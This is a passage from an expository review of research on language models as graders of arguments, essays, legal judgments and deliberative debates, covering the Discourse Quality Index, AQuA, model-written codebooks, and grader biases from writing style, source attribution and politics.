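The stronger models scored speeches lower than people did, by an amount that depended on where the speech came from. Ordinary severity would take about the same amount off every speech. Qwen-72B gave the human debaters' speeches about 4 on average, as people did, but gave GPT-2's speeches about 1.5, almost two points below the average people gave them. Adding a constant to the model's scores would correct those for GPT-2's speeches but make those for the debaters' speeches too high.

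Sternlicht and colleagues suggest that strong models are more decisive and exaggerate the gap between good and bad speeches, and point out that averaging the scores of 15 people smooths out extremes. Averaging narrows the spread of scores without changing their mean, so it cannot explain the models' lower averages. The models' lower scores may also be accurate, and the people generous. GPT-2 wrote fluent paragraphs that often led nowhere, and a rater who had never seen a machine write a speech may have given it credit for the attempt. The models did not mark down machine writing in general, since the best graders among them scored new speeches by GPT-4.1 above those of the human debaters.

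### School essays

School essays have more expert marks available than any other type of argumentative writing. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, compared five ways of using a model as a grader, four of them on essays. The test set was 235 argumentative essays by American pupils aged roughly 11 to 18. Two or three experts had given each essay one overall mark from 1 to 6.

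The simplest method gives a model the experts' whole rubric in one prompt and has it produce a mark. In the second, a model first rewrites the rubric to make it clearer and more detailed. The third splits the rubric into criteria and sub-criteria, scores each one and combines the scores using weights. The fourth uses a program that adjusts the prompt until it produces good results on practice essays written and marked by models. The table shows the average distance from the experts' mark as a share of the scale, so lower is better.

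| Grader | Whole rubric | Rewritten rubric | Split rubric | Adjusted prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.119 | 0.125 | 0.155 | 0.333 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.128 | 0.128 | 0.142 | 0.319 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.129 | 0.152 | 0.167 | 0.300 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.134 | 0.131 | 0.136 | 0.202 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.136 | 0.137 | 0.180 | 0.137 |
| Three non-experts | 0.159 | | | |

An error of 0.119 is between 0.6 and 0.7 of a mark. The non-experts were three administrative assistants who took a short training module and graded 47 essays each. GPT-4.1 with the whole rubric came significantly closer to the experts' grades than the non-experts did, and Dev and colleagues estimate that it cost less than a thousandth as much. They acknowledge that three people are a small sample. The essay results also lack a comparison with a program that gives every essay the average mark, so it's hard to say how much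 of the models' accuracy comes from reading the essays and how much from staying near the middle of the scale.

The adjusted prompts probably failed because they fitted the quirks of the artificial practice essays. The split rubric's poor results suggest that when the aim is an overall mark, asking for one works at least as well as building it from marks for separate criteria. They do not show that models are worse at judging separate criteria, because the experts had given only one overall mark, and the test measured how well the combined criteria predicted it. An expert who forms an overall impression may not weigh the criteria in any fixed way, and then no set of weights will reproduce the mark.

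These errors also limit how harsh or lenient the models can have been overall, because a grader's average bias can't be larger than its average error, ignoring direction. With the whole rubric, none of the five models can have been too harsh or too lenient by more than about 14% of the scale on average. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was harsher than that on Sunkavalli's Brazilian essays, so this reassuring result doesn't carry over to other models and other essays.

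### A legal examination

Legal writing is a harder case, because a judgment can be clear and well organized and still apply the wrong law. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. In the written part, candidates get the facts of a case and have two hours to write a reasoned judgment. The models had the same time limit as human candidates, and the official jury marked their answers by the same standards. None of the models passed this part.

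Karp and colleagues also had GPT-4o mark the judgments, and its assessments often diverged from the jury's. They took eight criteria from the examiners' documents, with a maximum number of points for each. Out of 100 points, the choice and use of legal provisions was worth 30, the analysis of the facts 30, the structure of the judgment 20, the wording of the ruling 10, and language, clarity and style together 10.

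With three candidates and one case, the study is too small to show how often a model would go wrong as an examiner, but it does suggest a plausible reason for the failure. Most of the points depend on whether the cited provisions exist and apply to the case, and the models that wrote the answers tended to cite provisions that did not. An examiner who doesn't know Polish procurement law thoroughly has to take such a citation on trust. GPT-4o had a detailed official rubric, which gave the number of points the law was worth but didn't include the law itself. In the terms of the Dagstuhl taxonomy, GPT-4o could recognize that a premise would support the conclusion if it were true, but it had little basis for judging whether the premise was acceptable.

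### Whether models judge the criteria separately

If a grader has a strong halo effect, its marks for cogency, relevance and sufficiency give a council little more information than a single mark would. Asking for each mark in a separate prompt roughly halved the halo effect in Sunkavalli's essay marks, so a good part of the similarity between a model's marks comes from asking for them all at once. The remaining similarity may be partly halo and partly real, since writers who choose relevant premises probably also tend to supply enough of them.

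Ordinary accuracy figures cannot show whether a model grades two qualities separately or gives the same marks for both. In the Dagstuhl experts' ratings, cogency and effectiveness correlate at 0.81. Suppose a model's cogency marks correlate with the experts' at 0.5, and the model repeats those marks for effectiveness. If the repeated marks carry no other information about effectiveness, they will correlate with the experts' effectiveness marks at about 0.5 × 0.81, or 0.41. The two correlations would suggest that the model can grade both qualities moderately well, even though it assessed only cogency.

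A better test is whether a model's marks for sufficiency match the experts' marks for sufficiency more closely than they match the experts' marks for relevance or clarity. The argument studies described here compare a model's marks on each criterion only with human marks on the same criterion. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* found that Llama-70B agreed with crowd workers on 53.0% of pairs for logic, 52.8% for rhetoric and 53.0% for dialectic, and concluded that no dimension was harder than another. The same three figures would appear if the model and the workers each applied one general preference to all three dimensions. Another version of the prompt made the model think through the parts of each dimension, such as whether the premises were acceptable, relevant and sufficient. Spelling out what logical quality consists of made almost no difference, with agreement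 at 52.4%, against 52.3% for the plain prompt.

Mirzakhmedova and colleagues asked about each dimension in a separate prompt, which avoids the worst of the halo effect. The models' agreement with people varied widely between dimensions, but this is weak evidence that the models judged each dimension separately. The experts gave low marks far more often on some dimensions than on others, so a model that gave a post the same mark on all fifteen would also have agreed well on some and badly on others.

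By definition, premises must be relevant to be sufficient, but relevance alone is not enough. A grader that distinguishes the two should therefore often give a high mark for relevance and a low one for sufficiency, and hardly ever the reverse. The high-street argument should get a 3 for relevance and a 1 for sufficiency. Adding a year of sales figures from several similar towns should raise only the sufficiency mark, and correcting the spelling should change neither. If all the marks rise together after each of these edits, they reflect one overall impression rather than separate judgements.

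Experts may let their opinion of an argument on one criterion affect their marks on others, which is known as the halo effect. If they do, a model that judged each criterion separately would disagree with them in those cases, and its measured accuracy might fall. Agreement with human marks is therefore a poor test of whether a model can separate the criteria, unless researchers know that the humans judged each one separately.

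### What is known of newer models

Some of these results are probably out of date. PaLM 2's refusals, Llama 2's random scores and GPT-3.5's trouble with sufficiency come from 2023 models and should not be treated as limits of the technology. The comparison on Webis-ArgQuality-20 used open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 generation, which are well behind the best models of 2026. RAND tested no reasoning models because they cost more and their marks are harder to reproduce. The Polish study used GPT-4o as the examiner, and at least one of the models it marked was newer.

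The faults in the methods still apply to newer models. Five runs of a new model form ten pairs with each other, as five runs of PaLM 2 did, and these pairs inflate alpha more when the model is more consistent. Posts on which experts agree are an easier test for any grader.

The evidence on newer models comes mostly from essays and is mixed. Sunkavalli tested 12 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, both from 2026, and found that their correlations with human scores all fell within a narrow range. More capable models did not agree much more closely with human graders, though inconsistent human scores could produce the same pattern by limiting how high any model's correlation can go.

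The Dagstuhl comparison needs repeating with current models for cogency, relevance and sufficiency in short public arguments. Each run would take only 912 prompts, three for each of the 304 posts. However, the posts and the experts' marks have been public since 2017, so a new model may have been trained on them, and its grades could partly reflect memorization. A convincing test would use new arguments, marked by several experts who had not seen each other's scores, and would report results for the disputed arguments as well as the easy ones.

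## Grading speeches and whole discussions

To judge how well a public meeting went, a council needs to assess how people answered, ignored and interrupted one another, as well as the arguments they made. Political scientists have coded such behaviour by hand for more than twenty years, mostly with the Discourse Quality Index (DQI). Coding a single debate can take weeks, so researchers have started using language models to do it.

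### The Discourse Quality Index

In *Measuring Political Deliberation* (2003), Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues turned Habermas's account of rational discourse into a coding scheme. Its unit is a speech, meaning what one person says at one point in a debate, and an interruption also counts as a speech. Coders code only the parts of a speech that contain a demand, which is a proposal about what should or should not be decided. They leave out clarifying questions and remarks on other subjects.

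Here is an invented speech. A shopkeeper, Mrs Hall, has just told the meeting that the high street should stay open to traffic because the shops need deliveries. A councillor replies:

> We should close the high street to cars. Shoppers could then cross the road safely, and the whole town would have cleaner air. Mrs Hall is right that the shops need deliveries, so let's allow vans in until ten each morning.

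| Category | Codes | The councillor's speech |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | 0: the speaker complains of an interruption, or a formal decision stops the speech; 1: normal | 1 |
| Level of justification | 0: no reason; 1: a reason with no clear link to the demand, or only an illustration; 2: one complete justification; 3: two or more | 3, for safety and clean air |
| Content of justification | 0: group interests; 1: neutral; 2a: the good of the greatest number; 2b: help for the least advantaged. A speech can get several codes | 0 for shoppers, 2a for the whole town |
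| Respect for the groups to be helped | 0: only negative remarks; 1: neutral; 2: at least one positive remark | 1 |
| Respect for other people's demands | The same three codes | 1, with no comment on keeping the street open |
| Respect for counterarguments | 0: ignored; 1: degraded; 2: acknowledged neutrally; 3: acknowledged and valued | 3, for "Mrs Hall is right" |
| Constructive politics | 0: no compromise; 1: a compromise that belongs to another debate; 2: one that fits this debate | 2, for the vans |

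These codes are a poor guide to whether the argument is any good. The councillor gets a 3 for justification by giving two complete reasons, and nobody checks whether the air would be cleaner. The argument from the neighbouring town would probably get only a 1, because it rests on an illustration.

The DQI also grades how a speech responds to earlier ones. Its code for counterarguments depends on the objections other speakers have raised, whereas a mark for global sufficiency covers the objections one could foresee. If Mrs Hall had objected that disabled visitors need to park, a reply about delivery vans would get a 0 for counterarguments, however well it anticipated other objections.

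Still, the category measures courtesy more than rebuttal. In a 1998 House of Commons debate that Steenbergen and colleagues coded, the Conservative MP Teresa Gorman answered an objection with "I hear what the hon. Lady says", which earned a 2. A speaker who refutes an objection in detail and also calls it silly gets a 1. Sincerity matters a great deal in Habermas's theory, but the scheme also omits it because coders can't observe what a politician really wants.

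Two of the scheme's inventors coded the 56 relevant speeches in that debate, which was about the government's policies for women. They agreed on 91.5% of 504 judgements. But a third of the judgements concerned three things that never varied: nobody complained of an interruption, everyone mentioned some group's interests, and nobody offered a compromise. Without these, agreement was 87%. Cohen's kappa was 0.84 for respect for demands, 0.75 for respect for groups and 0.62 for level of justification. It was lowest, at 0.56, for counterarguments, a category that both coders thought applied to only five speeches.

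Steenbergen and colleagues add up only the categories that vary and that rise and fall together. For the 1998 debate, their main total combined the level of justification (up to 3), any appeal to the common good (1) and respect for groups (up to 2). The councillor would get 5 out of 6 on that total, and would still get 5 after ignoring Mrs Hall completely and offering no compromise. They also calculated a total that included counterarguments, but it covered only ten speeches. Bächtiger and Lindell point out that researchers have not established thresholds for high and low deliberative quality, so it is also unclear what a good total would be.

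### AQuA and the cost of asking a question

Behrendt, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *AQuA*, automated a similar index for online comments. Trained coders had scored about 13,000 German Facebook comments from 0 to 3 on indicators such as justification, sarcasm and references to other users. Behrendt and colleagues used these scores to train twenty small additions to BERT, an early language model, each of which predicts one indicator. AQuA then combines the predictions:

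> raw score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₂₀f₂₀

Here f is the predicted score on an indicator and w is its weight. Each weight is the correlation between the trained coders' scores on that indicator and crowd workers' judgments of whether comments enriched the discussion. Proposing a solution has the largest weight, at 0.40, followed by justification at 0.29, while sarcasm has a weight of −0.15. The raw score can range from −1.67 to 4.99, and a last step rescales it to a range of 0 to 5.

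Some of the weights depend on very few comments. Referring to another user's personal characteristics has the third-largest weight, 0.21, which Behrendt and colleagues call surprising. Only one of the 178 comments behind that figure had a score above 0. Discrimination has a slightly positive weight because of eight comments.

A bigger problem for anyone grading a discussion is that questions, references to other users and references to their arguments all have negative weights. Behrendt and colleagues tried AQuA on transcripts of Europolis, an organized discussion among European citizens about migration and climate change. The lowest-scoring contribution was a question to a participant called Udo about how large the problem of worker migration was becoming. It got a 3 on each of those three indicators and a 0 on the others, so

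> raw score = 3 × (−0.073 − 0.038 − 0.028) = −0.42
>
> AQuA score = 5 × (−0.42 + 1.67) / 6.66 = 0.94

The question to Udo scored below 1.25, the AQuA score of a comment with a 0 on every indicator. The second-lowest contribution invited a participant called Aurore to speak. These scores are probably low because the crowd judged one comment at a time, and the value of a question lies mostly in the answer it gets. Berk, Tomas-Valiente Jorda and colleagues note in *What is a Good Conversation?* that theorists treat deliberative quality as a property of whole interactions. A platform that highlights comments with high AQuA scores, as *Supporting Online Discussions* (2024) proposes for the participation website adhocracy+, would rarely highlight a question.

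Language models can also get an average AQuA score close to that of people. In *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026), discussions among language models averaged 2.94, compared with 2.98 for the Europolis participants, though the models' scores varied far less. The score does not measure whether speakers believe what they say or have anything at stake.

### Codebooks written by models

AQuA needed thousands of hand-coded comments, whereas newer models can work from a codebook, a rubric for coders. In *Towards Qualitative Measurement at Scale*, Bosley (2024) gave models the DQI's instructions and compared their codes with human ones for about 1,000 US Congress speeches. Bosley reports that the models performed comparably to human coders, and that worked examples helped on most categories, with little further gain after 25 to 50 examples.

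In *From DQI to C-DQI*, Shizgal, Keinan and colleagues (2026) had models write the codebooks as well. They took transcripts of 100 committee meetings about bills in the Knesset, Israel's parliament, and divided them into 700 segments of up to 1,500 words. They used four methods, one of them in three versions, to produce six codebooks. Six models from different developers, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, then scored every segment on every category. A meeting's score on a codebook is the average over its segments and categories.

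| Codebook | How the researchers made it | Agreement between models (alpha) | Correlation with the quality proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original DQI | Adapted the 2003 categories | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| Top-down | Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote it from academic work on deliberation | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Bottom-up, English | Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote it from ten other transcripts | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Bottom-up, Hebrew | The same, with a prompt in Hebrew | 0.58 | 0.59 |
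| Bottom-up, corrected | The researchers merged and edited the two above | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Hybrid | Google's Gemini Notebook combined the academic work and the transcripts | 0.46 | 0.61 |

Shizgal and colleagues conclude that the bottom-up codebooks are more reliable than the others and about as valid. They argue that models from different developers have different biases, so if the models agree, the codebook must be clear and the scores don't just reflect one model's bias. This would follow if the models' errors were independent, but Kohli's panel of nine models was equivalent to only about two independent votes. The agreement does show that the six models apply a codebook in much the same way, which is necessary for a codebook to be usable, but all six might share an error, such as mistaking a calm meeting for a thoughtful one.

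The bottom-up codebooks may also have done better partly because they cover qualities that are easier to judge. The models agreed best on decorum, meaning whether people wait their turn and avoid shouting, with an alpha of 0.83 in the English bottom-up codebook. They agreed very poorly on level of justification, with an alpha of 0.08 using the original DQI and 0.20 using the top-down codebook. Gemini's bottom-up codebooks include a category for decorum but none for level of justification.

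The figure of 0.08 may come from scoring whole segments, so it doesn't show that models can't recognize a justified demand. Steenbergen and colleagues designed the justification category for one person's speech, while a typical Knesset segment contains about 50 turns by several people. Under the DQI's rule, two complete justifications anywhere in the segment would earn a 3. If most segments reach that level, the scores hardly vary, and alpha drops as it did for Ann and Ben's weak batch.

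Shizgal and colleagues accept that agreement does not establish validity, so they also compared the scores with a proxy for quality. Another model, GPT-6-luna, classified every run of three consecutive turns, 36,341 in all, as good deliberation (1) or not (0). Each meeting's proxy score is the average of these ratings. To check the model's ratings, two people rated 162 exchanges, with an alpha of 0.79, and the researchers discarded the 14 on which the two raters disagreed. GPT-6-luna matched the human rating on 41 of the 50 exchanges set aside for the final test, compared with the 36 it would have matched by answering 0 every time.

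That is little support for 36,341 verdicts, and the proxy also overlaps with the codebooks. Its instructions, which the human raters also followed, require an exchange to be respectful and reasoned. Respect is a category in all six codebooks, and several also cover reasons or evidence. The correlations of about 0.6 therefore mostly show that two sets of model judgements with overlapping definitions rise and fall together. Rankings of whole meetings by people who had sat through them would be a much better test.

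Even if we accept the proxy, it doesn't show that more agreement means better measurement. The Hebrew bottom-up codebook had the highest agreement but tied for the lowest correlation with the proxy. The top-down codebook, which had the highest correlation, ranked fourth on agreement. The differences in correlation are small enough that they may be due to chance.

### Four models and two human coders

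*Scaling Deliberative-Quality Measurement with Large Language Models* (Liu, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, contains the most direct comparison with human coders. Liu coded 200 passages of 20 to 200 words from House of Commons debates on public safety for level of justification, respect for groups, and counterarguments. The counterarguments scale differs from the DQI's. A speech scores 0 if it doesn't engage with an opposing position, 1 if it mentions one, and 2 if it addresses the reasons for that position.

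Liu wrote the codebook and was the lead coder. A trained collaborator independently coded the same passages. Four models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B) each scored every passage five times, and Liu combined their scores by taking medians. The table shows agreement as Gwet's AC1, with Cohen's kappa in brackets. Both measures count near misses as partial agreement.

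| Category | Lead and second coder | Models and lead coder | Models and second coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of justification | 0.78 (0.12) | 0.74 (0.10) | 0.87 (0.57) |
| Respect for groups | 0.94 (0.25) | 0.89 (0.23) | 0.93 (0.40) |
| Counterarguments | 0.48 (0.05) | 0.48 (0.10) | 0.76 (0.17) |

By either measure, the models agreed with the lead coder about as well as the second coder did. Liu had decided in advance to treat a difference of up to 0.10 as negligible, and the differences in all three categories were within that limit. But whether the agreement is good depends on the measure. Liu had planned to rely on kappa but openly switched to AC1 because most passages got the same mark, which lowers kappa.

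AC1 has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. With only yes and no answers, the expected agreement is 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of yeses. For Ann and Ben's weak batch, q is 0.1, so the expected agreement is 0.18 and AC1 is (0.8 − 0.18)/(1 − 0.18), or 0.76, even though they marked different arguments as sufficient. A high AC1 can therefore mean that two coders agree about the ordinary cases but not at all about the exceptions, which are usually what a reader of the scores wants to find.

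Liu's tables suggest that this happened. The lead coder gave 89% of passages a 1 for respect for groups, so a program that gave every passage a 1 would have matched the lead coder more often than the models did, at 80%. Always giving the most common mark would also have matched more often than the models on level of justification (70.5% to 48.5%) and counterarguments (50.5% to 45%). Exact agreement is a strict measure because it ignores near misses, but these results are hard to reconcile with Liu's view that the models could be the only coder for the first two categories.

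The models' most encouraging result is their kappa of 0.57 with the second coder on level of justification, close to the 0.62 that two of the DQI's inventors reached. Liu's prompt told the models to choose the lower mark when in doubt, and the second coder also gave high marks sparingly. A strict, explicit rule may explain why this category is workable for both people and models.

The two human coders scored counterarguments very differently. The lead coder gave a 2 to 47.5% of the passages, and the second coder gave a 2 to 1%. The lead coder gave credit for dealing with an objection even if the speaker had only reframed it, while the second coder wanted an explicit rebuttal that named the opposing position. The models also disagreed about what counted as dealing with an objection. For one answer about separation centres, three models gave a 2, a 1 and a 0 because they differed on whether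 to credit a reply to an objection that nobody had voiced.

Liu blames the wording of the codebook and recommends adding worked examples. That should help, but the models' prompt also left out the earlier speeches. It contained only the passage and the codebook, and it's difficult to tell whether a minister has answered an objection without seeing the objection.

### Which parts can be coded reliably

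Coders agree most on features they can point to in the text, such as an insult, a greeting or a proposal. AQuA's trained coders had an average alpha of 0.83 when marking how clearly such features were present, about twice the alpha for the experts who judged the quality of the Dagstuhl posts. Models can probably code decorum and open disrespect consistently too, although an index that rewards decorum may favour one style of speech.

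Coders can grade level of justification reasonably well if they see one speech at a time and have strict rules, and a council should check a sample by hand. Participation, respect for groups and constructive politics are harder to assess. Scores on these measures often hardly vary in parliamentary debates, so high agreement is weak evidence that coders would spot an unusual speech.

The main thing that scores for single arguments miss is whether speakers answer each other's arguments. Neither people nor models have yet coded this reliably, and for now people should judge it, with the earlier speeches in front of them. Adding all the categories into one total hides the differences in reliability between them. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), for example, uses such a total as its main outcome, so a group could raise its score by becoming more polite without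 answering any more objections.

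## The influence of style, source and political side on model grades

A group can raise its score on an index that counts politeness by becoming more polite, and anyone who reads the rubric can see why. Influences that the rubric omits or forbids, such as a writer's dialect, nationality or politics, are harder to notice. Comparing groups' average marks can't show whether such an influence exists, because one group may have written better arguments.

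### The matched-argument test

Researchers can isolate an influence by holding the argument fixed, changing one feature and comparing the grades. Here is the high-street argument in another style:

> shut the high st to cars, next town did it n their shops got loads more customers

This version has the same premises, conclusion and gaps between them as the earlier one. A grader might fairly give it a lower mark for appropriateness, which concerns style, but the marks for relevance and sufficiency should not change.

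Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, express the idea as a formula. A judgement J can depend on the qualities the grader is supposed to assess (Q), on other attributes of the text (Z) and on the surrounding context (C), such as a note about the author:

> J = f(Q, Z, C)

A grader is biased if changes in Z or C systematically shift its judgements while Q stays the same. A grader that accepts a false statistic because it lacks the knowledge to detect it has misjudged Q, which is an error but not a bias. The rubric determines which variable a feature belongs to. For example, spelling is part of Q when grading clarity but part of Z when grading sufficiency.

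One pair of texts is weak evidence, since marks vary between runs. If the differences between paired marks have a standard deviation of s, their average over n pairs has a standard error of s/√n. If s is 0.5 on a three-point scale, the standard error with 20 pairs is 0.11, and a real penalty of 0.1 would be hard to distinguish from noise. With 200 pairs the standard error falls to 0.035, and the same penalty would usually be detectable.

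It also matters whether verdicts change in both directions. Zhou and colleagues altered the texts or the context and reported the share of a grader's correct verdicts that became wrong. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this share was 10.2% across 12 kinds of alteration, or 384 verdicts. But another 291 verdicts changed from wrong to correct, so the net loss was 93 out of 4,504, or about 2%. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 1,087 verdicts became wrong and 118 became correct, a net loss of about 22%, which is much clearer evidence of bias.

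### Informal and non-native English

In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) tested whether changing an answer's writing style while keeping the content the same affects its grade. They wrote formal answers to 60 questions, 20 each in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They then made three variants of each answer, with grammar errors, informal language or non-native phrasing, 180 in all. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B graded the originals and the variants from 1 to 10. The prompt instructed the models to judge only the content and specifically not to penalize grammar, style or informal language. The table shows how many points the essays lost on average.

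| Change to the essay | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The penalties were also very consistent. The published effect sizes imply that Qwen took exactly one point off 18 of the 20 essays with non-native phrasing and nothing off the other two. Penalties in mathematics and programming were mostly close to zero.

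Jadhav and colleagues suspect that the models learned to associate informal writing with poor content because much of their training text is formal. They conclude that telling a model to ignore style is not enough. That is a fair reading of the results for these two models, but part of the penalty on essays could be deserved, because a change of style can alter an essay's content more easily than that of an answer like "x = 4". If a casual rewrite turns "many pupils" into "everyone", for example, the premise becomes less acceptable. The study also has one human mark per question, not one per version, so it can't show whether teachers with the same instructions would have done better.

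If Llama's penalty for informal language carried over to the council's consultation, a market trader who wrote informally would score about a fifth of the scale lower than a consultant who made the same argument in formal English.

Evidence from real pupils is harder to interpret. Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, had GPT-4o score about 5,600 American school essays from 1 to 6. In separate sessions, they asked it to guess whether each writer was a native speaker of English. Its guesses were right 82% of the time on average, but always answering "native" would have been right 90% of the time. On the one topic where a quarter of the writers were non-native speakers, GPT-4o was right 86% of the time, compared with 75% for always answering "native". So GPT-4o can detect some traces of a writer's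 first language.

When GPT-4o had correctly guessed whether a writer was a native speaker, its scores differed from the human marks by about 0.2 points more for non-native writers than for native ones. When it had guessed wrongly or made no guess, this difference nearly vanished. The 0.2 describes the size of the errors and not their direction, so it doesn't establish that GPT-4o marks non-native writers down. GPT-4o made its guesses and gave its scores in separate sessions, so the guess can't have influenced the score. The writers it recognized as non-native probably had more unusual phrasing than the others, which may have made their essays harder to score. Yang and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Yancey and colleagues, in which GPT-4's bias did not differ significantly by first language.

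### Length and signs of authority

Padding an answer misleads model graders more often than citing authorities does. Zhou and colleagues took pairs of chatbot answers and had a model rewrite them so that the worse answer was longer or cited impressive sources. A second model checked that the worse answer was still worse. Extra length overturned 11% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts, 31% of OpenAI o4-mini's and 66% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's. Citations overturned 3%, 6% and 28% respectively.

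People respond to the same cues. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used 3,016 pairs of replies from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and acknowledge any reply that changes it. Eight models, including GPT-5.5, played the original poster and judged whether each reply would have changed their view. Longer replies were more likely to succeed with both people (odds ratio 1.46) and models (1.36), as were replies with links to outside sources (1.16 and 1.11). A grader that matched human judgements of persuasiveness would therefore reward length too. Length and links may deserve some of this credit, because longer replies often contain more reasons and a link may lead to real evidence.

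### What the prompt reveals about the author

An author's identity can be a legitimate reason to accept a premise. If a traffic engineer says that 4,000 cars use the high street each day, the figure deserves more trust than the same figure from a passer-by. But the author's identity has no bearing on whether the premises support the conclusion.

*Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) reports the largest test of this influence. Four models (OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and Mistral) each wrote 50 statements on each of 24 contested topics, for a total of 4,800. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement under ten conditions, which produced 192,000 ratings. In one condition, the prompt gave no source. In the others, it attributed the statement to a person with no country given, a person from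 France, China or the United States, an unnamed language model, or one of the four models by name.

All four models agreed less with a statement when the prompt attributed it to a person from China. Across all topics, the agreement of DeepSeek Reasoner, itself a Chinese model, fell the most, by about 6 percentage points. On international politics, its agreement was 24 points lower than when the prompt named no source. Grok 2's was 14 points lower and o3-mini's 3, while Mistral's drop of 5 points was not statistically significant.

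DeepSeek Reasoner appears to have graded one statement by whether it matched the opinion expected of someone of the author's nationality, which suggests that simple hostility is not the whole explanation. The statement, which favoured Taiwan's independence, received 85% when attributed to "a person" and 0% when attributed to "a person from China". The model's explanation for the 0% was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle, under which Taiwan is part of China. On the war in Gaza, DeepSeek Reasoner agreed slightly more with statements attributed to Chinese authors, by about 1 point.

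These ratings measure agreement with a statement, not the quality of an argument. A fair grader can reject a conclusion and still give the argument for it a 3 for relevance. But models do not always keep the two separate. Germani and Spitale found that DeepSeek Reasoner's written reasoning showed a tension between assessing the quality of an argument and keeping to the Chinese government's position. If this tension affects the model's marks, they partly reflect a government's view that nobody put in the rubric.

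Source effects may be weaker when the grader has a narrow task. In *Poli-Bias* (2026), model graders compared pairs of chatbot answers about international conflicts and scored them for unequal treatment of the two countries. The main grader had to score five kinds of bias separately and support each score with quotations. Hiding the countries' names changed the scores only slightly. The task was too different from Germani and Spitale's to show that the strict format explains the smaller effect. Either way, a council can avoid most of the problem by removing names and affiliations before grading.

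### Speeches written by models

A model's writing style is still visible when the author's name is removed. Sternlicht and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 152 debate speeches, two for each of their 76 topics. Five of the best graders, each from a different model family, all gave these speeches a higher average score than speeches by expert human debaters.

A preference for their own writing can't fully explain this, because the five models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, neither of which comes from OpenAI. Presentation is a more plausible explanation. The human speeches were transcripts of recordings, and a debater who is easy to follow aloud can look disorganized on the page. GPT-4.1's speeches came in neat paragraphs, with an opening, three arguments and a summary. When Sternlicht and colleagues analysed Llama's explanations for its scores, GPT-4.1's speeches stood out for coherence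 and clarity.

The GPT-4.1 speeches may also have been better. Chen and colleagues cite experiments in which arguments written by models persuaded people as well as human ones did, or better. But people never rated the GPT-4.1 speeches, so Sternlicht and colleagues go beyond their evidence in saying that modern models can outperform humans at this task. To separate the explanations, researchers could edit the human transcripts into clean paragraphs without changing the arguments, and have people and models score all the versions. If the gap mostly closed, presentation would be the main cause.

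If model graders favor prose edited by a chatbot, a resident who has a chatbot tidy up a submission would gain marks without adding a reason. For a market trader marked down for informal English, this might only cancel the penalty, but residents who don't use a chatbot would fall further behind.

### When different models agree

There is good evidence that Claude, Llama and GPT don't grade speeches by independent standards. If all three prefer the same speeches, their agreement is therefore weaker evidence of quality than agreement among independent graders would be.

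In the ChangeMyView study, Cohen's kappa between any two models ranged from 0.19 to 0.55, whereas kappa between a model and the original posters never exceeded 0.18. Noise in the human verdicts could explain this gap, as it could for the crowd workers' choices in Webis-ArgQuality-20. But noise would only weaken the link between a reply's features and its success, and one link was reversed. Replies that used different vocabulary from the original post did better with people (odds ratio 1.15) and worse with the models (0.91). The models seem to share a bias toward replies that stay close to the post, while people were more open to something new.

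When Chen and colleagues prompted the models to predict the poster's reaction as outside observers, instead of playing the poster, all eight became more likely to judge that a reply had failed. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the share of judgements that wrongly counted a reply as successful fell from 38% to 9%.

Germani and Spitale also describe close agreement between models. When no source was given, the four models' average agreement with the statements was above 90% for every combination of writer and rater. But this figure measures how strongly the models endorsed the statements and, like Ann and Ben's 80% on the weak batch, is not corrected for chance. The models did differ on Taiwan, where DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement averaged 92% with its own statements and 56% with Grok 2's.

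Choosing models with different politics does not guarantee independent errors either. *PoliticsBench* (2026) used three graders from different parts of the political range, with Grok 4.1 furthest to the right and GPT-4.1 mini furthest to the left, to place chatbot answers on a scale from left (positive) to right (negative). Their agreement (kappa) was between 0.84 and 0.91. As a check, the graders also scored a clearly left-wing answer, a clearly right-wing one and a balanced one, which received averages of 50, −62 and 15.5. All three put the balanced answer somewhat to the left. If that was a mistake, a council that averaged their scores would have kept it, but the check included only one balanced answer, and that answer may have leaned left.

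### Models' political opinions

Most research on political bias in language models concerns their opinions. In *Large Means Left*, Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) tested models with the Wahl-O-Mat, a German questionnaire that compares a voter's views with the parties' positions. The models leaned towards left-wing parties, and the larger models leaned most strongly. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, describes a study in which more than 10,000 Americans rated 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-wing slant in nearly all the models' answers.

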